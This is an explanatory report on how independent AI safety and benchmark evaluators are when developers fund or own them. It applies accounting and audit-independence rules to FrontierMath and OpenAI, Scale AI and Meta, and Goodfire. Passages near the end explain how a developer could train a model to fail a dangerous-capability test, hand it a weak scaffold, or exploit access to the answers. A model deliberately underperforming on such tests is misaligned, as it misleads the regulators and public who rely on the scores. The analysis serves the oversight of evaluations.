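# Independence of AI safety evaluations commissioned from parties related to the developer

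## The rules on related parties, arm's length and auditor independence

AI safety evaluations are tests or reviews of an AI model, or of a developer's safety practices, that end in a finding, such as that a model gives no useful help with building a biological weapon or that a company follows its own security policy. Developers carry out many evaluations themselves. They also rely on outside evaluators, and report the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Some of these evaluators depend on fees or grants from the developer whose model they test. Others are partly owned by the developer, and nearly all need its permission to see non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer typically gives outsiders this access under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that it can substantially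 influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

When a developer cites a favourable safety result from an organisation that it funds or partly owns, readers have to judge what they can infer from it. People often turn to accounting and tax law for help, where dealings between connected parties are an old problem. They borrow from two sets of rules and do not always keep them apart. The rules on related parties and the arm's-length principle cover transactions between connected businesses, while those on auditor independence cover who may vouch for a company's accounts. Regulators wrote both for financial reporting and taxation, so it is a separate question how far either applies to AI evaluation.

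### Who counts as a related party

Many countries take their accounting definition of a related party from the International Accounting Standards Board's (IASB's) *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures* (2009), or IAS 24. It requires disclosures so that readers of a company's accounts know that the company's connections may have affected its profit or financial position. The IASB gives the example of a company that sells goods to its parent at cost, on terms it might not give another customer. Connections can also have an effect without any transaction. For example, a parent may tell a subsidiary not to do research and development. None of this implies wrongdoing, and the IASB calls such relationships a normal feature of business.

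IAS Plus' *IAS 24*, a summary from the accounting firm Deloitte, gives the definition as two lists, one for people and one for organisations. Nearly everything on them concerns power over decisions. A person is related to a company if he or she controls it alone or jointly, has significant influence over it, or belongs to its key management. That person's close family members are also related to it. An organisation is related to a company if the two belong to the same corporate group, or if one is a joint venture or an associate of the other. An associate is a business over which an investor has significant influence but not control. An organisation that a related person controls also counts, as do some others, such as the company's own pension fund.

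Paragraph 11 limits who counts as a related party. Providers of finance are not related parties simply because of their normal dealings with a company, even though the IASB concedes that they may affect its freedom of action. A customer or supplier is not a related party merely because the company depends on its business, and two companies are not related simply because they have a director in common. A testing laboratory that earns nine tenths of its income from one AI developer is therefore not a related party of that developer for that reason alone.

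The words "simply" and "merely" allow for exceptions. If the developer also had the power to appoint most of the laboratory's board, it would have control, and the IASB directs accountants to look at the substance of a relationship and not only its legal form. Still, checking only whether an evaluator is a "related party" in the accounting sense will miss many of the relationships that cause the most worry.

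A company must name its parent and its ultimate controlling party, whether or not it has done any business with them. For each kind of related party it has dealt with, it must also disclose the nature of the relationship, the amount of the transactions and any outstanding balances. A transfer of services counts as a transaction even if nobody charges for it, so free testing would be included.

IAS 24 also restricts when a company may describe a transaction as "arm's length", meaning on terms that two unconnected parties, each pursuing its own interest, would agree. Under paragraph 23, a company may state that it dealt with a related party on terms equivalent to these only if it can substantiate the statement. A company that wants to write "we paid the market rate" therefore needs evidence of a market, which may be hard to find for a service that only a handful of organisations offer.

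Item 404 of Regulation S-K separately requires companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose transactions with related persons. The current text is in *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. A company must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which it takes part and a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, large shareholders, and the immediate families of all three, including in-laws. The company must give the person's name and connection to the company, the value of the transaction, and the value of the person's interest. It must also describe its procedure for approving such transactions and identify any that did not go through it.

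If a director of an AI developer owned a quarter of an evaluator, and the developer paid that evaluator $500,000, the developer would normally have to report the payment under Item 404. The same payment would fall outside Item 404 if only the developer itself held shares in the evaluator, because the rule concerns what insiders with power over the company might take out of it. In keeping with that purpose, a company need not report a transaction if competitive bids set the price, or if the insider's only interest is a seat on the other company's board or a stake of less than 10%, counting the stakes of other related persons. Competitive bidding helps address the suspicion that an insider has overcharged, but it has little bearing on whether the winning bidder will write an honest report.

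The $120,000 figure may change. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising it, and the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal from November 2026, lists Item 404 among the rules to amend. The amendments could not take effect before the 2027 season of shareholder meetings, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), so the present rule still applies.

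### The arm's-length price

Tax authorities go further than disclosure by changing the price used to calculate tax. A multinational group can lower its tax bill by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country overcharge a parent in a high-tax one, which moves profit to the low-tax country. To counter this, governments apply the arm's-length principle, which requires a group to calculate its taxable profit as if its members were independent of each other. The OECD (2022), the intergovernmental body that publishes the main guidelines on the subject, calls the principle the international consensus on valuing cross-border transactions between associated enterprises. According to the OECD (2025), 117 members of its international tax framework, which together account for 96% of world GDP, have written the principle into their law.

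In a hypothetical example, an AI developer owns a testing laboratory in a lower-tax country. The laboratory evaluates the developer's new model and charges the developer $2.0m, which reduces the developer's taxable profit at home. The home country's tax authority looks for similar work between unconnected parties and finds five laboratories that charged their clients $1.2m, $1.3m, $1.4m, $1.5m and $1.6m. It uses those prices to establish an arm's-length range.

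A price inside the range, such as $1.5m, needs no adjustment, according to an account of British practice by RegFollower, a tax news service. The subsidiary's actual price is outside the range, so the procedure in the OECD's *TPG2022 Chapter III paragraph 3.61* (2022) applies. The company can first argue that the authority has the range wrong, perhaps because its laboratory ran far more tests than the other five. If the argument fails, the authority must pick a point within the range and adjust the price to it. According to the OECD's *TPG2022 Chapter III paragraph 3.62* (2022), any point in the range is arguably good enough if the comparison prices are all highly and about equally reliable. If doubts remain about how comparable they are, a central value such as the median or the mean reduces the risk of error.

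Here the authority takes the median, $1.4m. It treats the parent as having paid that amount and adds the other $0.6m back to the parent's taxable profit. Unless the laboratory's country reduces the laboratory's taxable profit by the same amount, the group pays tax on the $0.6m twice. Double taxation is the other problem the OECD wants its guidelines to limit.

The result depends heavily on which companies are used for comparison. RegFollower lists, as an example, 16 companies that do contract research in computing, of which only the three that work solely on software may closely match the business under review. If the authority in the invented case decided that only the two most expensive laboratories had done comparable work, the median would rise to $1.55m and the adjustment would fall to $0.45m. The method works only in a market with enough unconnected buyers and sellers to establish an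 arm's-length price.

The parent pays more tax, but the laboratory's report, including its finding that the model is safe, does not change. The people who wrote it still work for a company that the developer owns, and the tax authority has no reason to check whether they were right.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor's statement that a company's accounts are fair is useful to investors only if the auditor was free to reach the opposite conclusion. When the SEC overhauled its auditor independence requirements in 2000, it reasoned that investors who do not believe an auditor is independent will take little confidence from the audit opinion.

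Rule 2-01 of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* requires an auditor to be independent of the client both in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind, the capacity to judge impartially. No outsider can observe it, and auditors may misjudge their own, since people can be biased while sincerely believing they are not. Independence in appearance is easier to test because it depends on ties that other people can see. Whatever the auditor's actual state of mind, the SEC does not recognise the auditor as independent if a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that the auditor is not capable of objective and impartial judgment.

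Because this observer is well informed, a tie that looks terrible in a headline may be trivial to them once its terms are taken into account, and a tie that nobody has disclosed still counts against the auditor. Actual readers of an evaluation seldom know as much, so related-party disclosure is still useful because it gives them some of the facts they need to judge independence.

In applying the test, the SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has the auditor checking his or her own work, puts the auditor in the position of a manager or employee, or turns the auditor into the client's advocate. The rule then lists particular ties that defeat independence. The list is explicitly incomplete, but it is strict:

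- Shareholdings. An audit firm may not hold any direct investment in its client, not even one share, and the client may not hold any direct investment in the audit firm. The client's officers and directors may not own more than 5% of the firm. Loans between the two sides are mostly out as well, apart from a few ordinary consumer ones such as home mortgages and car loans.
- Employment. Nobody at the firm may work for the client or sit on its board. If a member of the audit team leaves for a senior financial post at the client, the firm loses its independence unless a cooling-off period of about a year has passed. A former employee of the client may join the firm, but must keep away from the audit of any period in which he or she worked for the client.
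- Business relationships. The firm may sell the client professional services and may buy from it as an ordinary consumer. Any other direct business relationship is off limits, and so is an indirect one if it is material.
- Non-audit services. Even the professional services have limits. The firm may not keep the client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audit, recruit its executives or act as its lawyer. Some of these bans lapse if the results will reasonably escape the audit, because their purpose is to stop auditors from marking their own work.
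- Contingent fees. The firm may not accept a fee that depends on what it finds.

To limit familiarity between auditor and client, the partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five consecutive years and stay off it for another five. The client's audit committee, a group drawn from its board, must approve the engagement so that managers do not choose on their own who reviews their figures.

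These rules may loosen. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, told a webinar in July 2026 that the agency might revisit provisions that have become antiquated, though it would not propose anything before 2027, according to the CAQ's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). (The CAQ, or Center for Audit Quality, represents US audit firms.)

Rule 2-01 does not prohibit the largest tie between auditor and client, which is that the client pays for the audit (the auditee-pays model). The profession's own rule-makers accept that this is a problem. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that national bodies adopt. The Australian version, APESB (2022), states that when an auditor negotiates fees with a client and the client pays them, this creates a "self-interest" threat to independence. The payment itself creates the threat, even when the fee is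 ordinary.

The IESBA's remedy is to limit how much an auditor depends on any one client. Its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) sets a threshold of 15% of the firm's total fees for any one client that is a public interest entity. This category includes listed companies and banks, as *Fees charged to audit clients* from the ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, explains. A firm that takes in $20m a year reaches the threshold when one such client pays $3m. After two years above the threshold, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit, and after five it must normally step down. The firm must also publish fee information so that others can judge its independence.

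British limits are tighter for listed clients. According to the ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*, a listed client can normally provide up to 5% of a firm's total fees without further steps, while the firm must decline or give up an unlisted client's work if it expects the fees to exceed 15% of its total regularly. A firm whose clients are all the same size needs at least seven of them to stay below 15%. Whether such limits are enough has to be judged from past audits, among which Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron are the best-known failure.

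### The same contract under both bodies of rules

The related-party rules and the auditor independence rules differ most clearly over the relationships that paragraph 11 of IAS 24 excludes. Providing finance does not by itself make two parties related, but Rule 2-01 bars most loans between auditor and client. Sharing a director does not make two companies related either, but an audit firm with a partner on its client's board is not independent. The last exclusion is economic dependence, which is what the IESBA's threshold measures. The rules differ because they serve different purposes. A lender or a big customer usually bargains hard, so accountants have no special reason to distrust the price. But a laboratory that bargains hard over its fee may still fear losing the customer.

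The invented laboratory can be run through both, with a few changes to the contract. The last column applies the auditors' rules by analogy.

| Contract for the evaluation | Is the laboratory a related party? | Is the price fair? | Would an auditor in this position be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the laboratory and pays $2.0m | Yes | No; the tax authority adjusts it to $1.4m | No, because the client owns the firm |
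| Developer owns the laboratory and pays $1.4m | Yes | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Laboratory has other owners; $1.4m, due only if the model passes | No | Yes, by the standard of the other five | No, because the fee is contingent |
| Laboratory has other owners; fixed fee of $1.4m, half of its income | No, under paragraph 11 | Yes | Doubtful; the share is far above 15% |
| Laboratory has other owners; fixed fee of $1.4m, 4% of its income | No | Yes | Probably, if the full facts reveal no other tie |

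The first two rows differ only in price, and correcting the price does not make the evaluation more independent. In the third and fourth rows, the laboratory is unrelated and the price is fair, but a reader would still have good reason to hesitate before relying on the finding. Related-party rules address whether a price is fair, but a reader of a safety result needs to know whether the evaluator's word can be trusted, which is what auditor-independence rules address.

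If a developer can show that it paid the market rate, that is weak evidence that the finding is reliable, because it rules out an inflated fee as a disguised reward for a welcome answer. It does not rule out the influence of a shareholding or of the hope of a second contract at the same rate. An evaluator that fails the independence tests may still be right. Readers should not trust its word alone as they would an independent audit, but they can still rely on any evidence they can check for themselves.

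### The ties an AI evaluator can have

An evaluator can be tied to a developer in several ways at once:

- Ownership: the developer holds shares in the evaluator, the evaluator holds shares in the developer, or one investor has a stake in both. If one controls the other, or a third party controls both, they are affiliates.
- Fees: the developer pays for the evaluation, or for other evaluations that the evaluator hopes to keep doing.
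- Grants: the developer gives the evaluator money or free computing credits without buying a particular piece of work. An evaluator that receives fees or grants from a developer that does not own it is a funded party.
- Trade: the two do other business together, for example because the evaluator also sells the developer training data or software.
- Access: the evaluator needs the developer's models, internal data and future invitations in order to work at all, which can make it dependent even if no money changes hands.
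- Staff: people move from one to the other, have relatives or close friends there, or work as embedded evaluators inside the developer's offices.
- Shared donors: a foundation or wealthy individual that supports the evaluator also has money in the developer, or close links to the people who run it.

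## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by OpenAI

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, published FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing AI models) of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems and kept them secret so that no model could have been trained on the answers. The leading models at the time solved about 2%. Epoch did not name the organisation that paid for the work.

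On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath's problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch added a line to its research paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for its support. Readers could guess from that line that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but not that it owned the problems and had most of the answers.

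Many of the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role either. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use them. The arrangement became a public controversy in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained about it on the forum LessWrong. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a sceptic about human-level AI, who accused OpenAI of presenting o3 so as to make the company look closer to human-level AI than it was.

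### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published a month after the o3 announcement, set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. Epoch had approached several possible funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. (A holdout set is test questions kept from the developer, in whole or in part, so that someone else can check a score.) Epoch was still finalising this set when it published the terms.

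Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, so rival developers could not have the same access as OpenAI unless OpenAI agreed.

The contract also required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could publicly disclose its involvement. Epoch asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract did not, however, stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch accepts that it should have told them more systematically.

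OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal, according to Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director. Even a written version would not have stopped a developer from running successive versions of a model on the benchmark and keeping whichever changes raise the score. This practice gradually makes the score a worse guide to how the model does on other problems. When Meyer wrote about the dispute, OpenAI had not answered a question about whether it had used its access in training o3. OpenAI has separately denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders have no way to check this.

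### Why Epoch's score was lower

After OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch tested it and published the result on 18 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports a score of about 10%. Several other things had changed between OpenAI's test and Epoch's, so the lower score does not by itself show that OpenAI had inflated its figure or that its access to the answers had helped.

One difference was the model, since OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December. OpenAI later confirmed to ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available for each question. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives both versions' scores on the first edition of the benchmark. The pre-release version scored 76% on a low computing budget and 88% on a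 high one, while the public o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting.

The public o3 also did much worse than the preview on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that OpenAI had not commissioned. This makes an innocent explanation of the FrontierMath gap more plausible, but the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not directly trained the public model on it. OpenAI also gave ARC Prize credits for some of the testing, so ARC Prize is a funded party too.

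Scores also depend on how the test is run. Developers and evaluators put a model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools such as the programming language Python and manages its attempts at a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or allowed more computing time. The effects of such differences might be large. OpenAI reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, when it could use Python, and Epoch's own test gave 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by an employee of the European AI Office. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that OpenAI's runs had involved drastically longer reasoning than ordinary users could get.

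Finally, OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch's later set had 290. This difference cannot explain the whole gap. The public o3 solved about 10% of the later set, or 29 problems. Suppose that the later set included all 180 early problems and that the model failed all 110 new ones. It would then have solved 29 of the original 180, or 16%, well short of 25%. Differences in the model or in how OpenAI ran it probably contributed too.

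Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each change contributed, because Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs. The gap is therefore poor evidence of cheating. Epoch's retest is also poor evidence against cheating, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems. If those solutions had been included in the public o3's training, they would have raised Epoch's score too.

The retest is some evidence of Epoch's independence in fact. Epoch published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's headline figure while OpenAI was paying it to write more problems. However, Epoch took four months to do so, and the contract had protected its right to publish.

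### What a fair price would have changed

Epoch's statement of terms doesn't show whether OpenAI paid the market rate. Even if OpenAI did, the December score would have been just as hard to interpret, for three reasons.

Readers did not know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, so they had no reason to treat the result with extra caution. Disclosure solves this problem, which exists even when the price is fair. The accounting rules on related parties would probably not have required disclosure, since paragraph 11 of IAS 24 normally excludes customers.

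Second, OpenAI had privileged access to the test. The arm's-length standard helps even less here, because the problem came from ordinary commercial terms. A customer who commissions work usually expects to own it and see it, and Epoch AI describes OpenAI's ownership as typical of commissioned work. Two unconnected companies negotiating a fair price could easily have signed the same contract.

Third, OpenAI produced the score itself. It chose the model version, the scaffold and the computing budget, and decided when to announce the result. This problem also doesn't depend on how much OpenAI paid for the questions. The remedy is for someone else to run the test and publish the settings, as Epoch did in April.

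A holdout set guards against privileged access to a benchmark's solutions. If a developer has trained on the solutions it can see, or tuned its model to those questions, the model should do better on them than on comparable questions whose solutions the developer has never had. A holdout set doesn't address undisclosed funding, but it does limit the sponsor's control over the score, because a developer without the answer key needs someone else to grade its model's answers.

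Epoch was still developing the holdout set when OpenAI announced o3. According to The Decoder, Glazer said he believed OpenAI's figure was accurate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on that set. His opinion was informed, but it came from a party OpenAI had funded, and he was right to separate it from what Epoch could verify.

### A holdout set in use

By 2026 Epoch was publishing the comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* covers GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model that Epoch tested before its release. The main part of the benchmark, Tiers 1–3, then had 290 private problems. OpenAI had access to all of them and to the solutions for 237. Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI commissioned later, had 48 private problems. OpenAI had 28 of these with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the questions and answers for the other 20.

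| Part of the benchmark | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

In Tiers 1–3, the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see, but in Tier 4 it did worse on them. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. The Tier 4 result in particular is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's models do well mainly because of this access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them from the 20 that Epoch had held back.

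These holdout sets are too small to settle the matter, though. With 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 15 points either way, so the figures are compatible with anything from no advantage to a 25-point advantage. The held-out problems might also be harder than the rest. Epoch could check that by splitting the scores of a model from a rival company that has never had the solutions. If that model also does 10 points worse on the held-out problems, their difficulty is the likely reason.

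OpenAI has the text of the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. The Tier 4 arrangement is stricter, but a developer that hosts its own model could still record the questions as Epoch submits them. Epoch cited data security as its reason for running a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers.

### Ownership and disclosure since 2025

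Besiroglu apologised in January 2025 and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It later conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. For future benchmarks, Epoch committed to keeping ownership and giving AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the questions or offering any company access for a fee.

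The practice appears to have changed. When xAI, the developer of the Grok models, paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and the free computing credits alongside the results. It also said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish every result. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, though technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the organization's larger donations, and evaluators now have a formal standard for such disclosures.

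The basic arrangement for the original benchmark remains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current page for the hardest problems, carries a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. The page also describes a serious defect unrelated to funding. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

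Scores have since risen so far that OpenAI's access matters less. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, led the new version at its launch with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that by late September OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on Tier 4 in a test run by Epoch. Epoch removed only seven problems from Tier 4 in the revision, so at least 13 of the 20 it had held back should have remained, and a perfect score means the model solved those too.

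Epoch has set up its newer benchmarks differently. It alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026 with problems that no mathematician had solved. Epoch sells anyone access to the computer programs that check each proposed solution. At the launch OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI is still a customer of the organisation that tests its models, but it no longer has a contractual right to exclude its competitors.

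Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that requires even less trust. Its 68 problems are public and were all unsolved when Epoch put the set together in August 2026, so no sponsor could have bought the answers in advance. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so anyone who doubts a published proof can run the check again.

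### Why a mathematics test matters for safety

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and a high score does not imply any particular danger. The essay by the European AI Office employee argues that the safety case for benchmarks is simpler when they measure dangerous capabilities. For instance, a company might promise stronger safeguards once its model reaches a certain score on a test of biological weapons knowledge.

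OpenAI wanted a high score in mathematics, but a developer that wants to release a model has reason to hope for a low score on a test of weapons knowledge. If the developer had access to the questions, it could train the model to refuse or fail them while still answering similar ones. A holdout set can catch this too, since the model would do noticeably better on the questions the developer had not seen.

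Control over how the test is run is harder to deal with. A developer could get a reassuring result by giving the model little computing time and poor tools, and a holdout set would not reveal this because the score would fall on both sets of questions. Having an outsider run the test would not be enough either. If o3-mini's two scores had come from a test of weapons knowledge, the outside evaluator's 11% would have been falsely reassuring, and the developer's 32% would have been closer to what the model could do. An outside evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs the developer's best tools and a large computing budget, and usually has to depend on the developer for both.

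Many safety evaluations also have no answer key to hold back, unlike a set of mathematics problems. When an evaluator judges that a company's security is adequate, for example, readers have to rely much more on the evaluator's independence.

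## Evaluators tied to a developer by shares or business

Epoch AI is a non-profit, so OpenAI could buy FrontierMath's problems but not shares in Epoch AI. Some commercial evaluators, however, have AI companies as shareholders or business partners. These ties are similar enough to those in company law that the accountants' and auditors' rules can be used to assess them.

### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI mainly labels data, hiring people to sort and annotate the examples that developers use to train models, but it also evaluates models. Its SEAL leaderboards, which have included Meta's Llama models, rank competing developers' models largely on questions that Scale keeps private. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose Scale as an outside evaluator.

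Four months later Meta bought 49% of the company. A Scale spokesperson said Meta would invest $14.3bn and have no voting power (The American Bazaar, 2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta with a few colleagues and took charge of a research lab there, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. He kept his seat on Scale's board. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which advised Scale, states that Scale would pass the proceeds to its shareholders and other holders of vested equity. At a start-up, these holders usually include staff.

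Scale became a related party of Meta if Meta gained significant influence over it, meaning the power to take part in its financial and operating decisions without controlling them. IAS 28, the IASB's standard on associates, presumes significant influence once an investor holds 20% of the votes. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so the presumption does not apply and an accountant would look for other evidence. IAS 28 lists five kinds, one of which can be enough: a seat on the board, a part in policy-making, material transactions between the two companies, an exchange of managers, and the supply of essential technical information.

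Meta and Scale have at least two of these ties. Meta was already one of Scale's largest customers, according to the newsletter Platformer, and Fortune (2025) reports that the deal would substantially expand their business together. Wang, Scale's chief executive, also became a senior manager at Meta. His seat on Scale's board is harder to classify, because he works for Meta but founded Scale and may hold the seat in his own right. A shared director is not enough by itself.

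Meta therefore probably has significant influence over Scale, which would make Scale its associate and a related party. (Meta reports under American accounting rules, which use a similar test.) But this classification could change even if the conflict of interest stayed much the same. If Wang left the board and Meta bought less data, an accountant might decide that Meta no longer had significant influence, even though it still owned 49% of the company that ranked its models.

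SEC Rule 2-01 bans auditors outright from auditing their own shareholders, so Meta's stake would disqualify Scale from auditing Meta whether or not the shares carried votes.

Because its shares carry no votes, Meta cannot dismiss Scale's managers over a poor score. It probably has more leverage as a customer, and the deal may have increased that leverage. Scale also worked for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a person who spoke to Platformer said that Scale expected both to leave. While Scale served all three, flattering one would have risked annoying the others. Their departure would remove that risk and make Scale more dependent on Meta, even if Meta spent no more. For example, if a customer provides $20m of a company's $100m income, its share rises from a fifth to a quarter when two others paying $10m each leave.

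Scale responded to such worries within a week. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) write that Scale "remains an independent company". They promise that Meta will have no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. They add that Wang will stay out of day-to-day management and that the company's conflict-of-interest rules include recusal.

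These promises are mainly for customers who feared that Meta would see their data. They also give the leaderboards some protection, because without access to Scale's systems Meta cannot read the private test questions there. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath caused that problem. But Lennon and Levinson do not mention the leaderboards or the government work, and do not say whether Scale will go on ranking Meta's models. The certifications they cite, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, concern information security, so an auditor checking for those would have no reason to notice a scoring method that favored Meta.

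Private questions also make a biased ranking harder to detect, because outsiders cannot repeat the test. If Scale ranks a Meta model on such a test, it should at least state Meta's stake beside the score. A stronger safeguard would be for an unconnected evaluator to run the same questions on Meta's models and a few of its rivals', since a ranking can favour Meta by scoring its rivals too low.

### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

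Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists Goodfire as one of four outside assessors that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will mostly monitor and debug training runs, and that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

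Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire the year before. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in its Series A, usually a start-up's first large funding round, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on why the company took part. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* calls this Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Anthropic was also linked to Goodfire indirectly, through earlier seed money from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo and Anthropic lead jointly. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, and it took a seat on Goodfire's board.

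It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Unless Anthropic has bought more shares, its percentage stake has probably shrunk. Work-Bench, another investor, reports that Goodfire later raised $150m at a valuation of $1.25bn. If that valuation includes the new money, the percentage stakes of investors who did not take part fell by about an eighth.

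A competitor's stake can make an evaluator too harsh on a developer, although the usual worry is that evaluators will be too kind. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to many of the same customers, and a report that OpenAI had missed signs of misbehaviour during training could send some of them to Anthropic, even if the report was wrong. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would therefore be too harsh on OpenAI.

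Anthropic could also have less obvious reasons to prefer a mild report about OpenAI. An alarming one might lead governments to restrict every leading developer. And as a shareholder in Goodfire, Anthropic would gain if Goodfire won more work from OpenAI.

Goodfire has its own reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down. That price would be at least four times Goodfire's valuation in its last funding round. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's leaders value their independence. But OpenAI might make another offer, and a hostile evaluation from Goodfire could make that less likely.

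If the figures are roughly right, OpenAI's possible future payment matters more to Goodfire's founders than anything a small shareholder is likely to do. So the stake held by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, may be the weaker conflict, even though it looks stranger. Readers cannot assume that the two conflicts cancel out, because they may affect different people or different parts of a report, but they can check which one could explain a particular finding. Anthropic's stake is little reason to doubt Goodfire if it clears OpenAI, and Goodfire's hopes of more business from OpenAI are little reason to doubt it if it criticises OpenAI.

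A competitor's stake also puts confidential information at risk. Goodfire's researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, which Anthropic would presumably like to know about. Even if nobody leaks anything, OpenAI may show the researchers less, and they may then miss problems. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about evaluators' staff taking proprietary information to rivals.

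Medicine already has rules for conflicts of this kind. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write joint guidelines for doctors. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations, is more lenient. It requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

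The specific bans in Rule 2-01 on financial auditor independence concern ties between the audit firm and its client, so a competitor's shares in the firm would fall under the rule's general "reasonable investor" test. A passive stake of 1% would probably pass, but a stake with a veto over the firm's decisions probably would not.

### Faculty, Accenture and Anthropic

Faculty is a British AI company that tests models for AI developers and builds systems for governments and businesses. The consulting firm Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026. Accenture also appointed Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, as its chief technology officer (Accenture, 2026), and he holds both posts.

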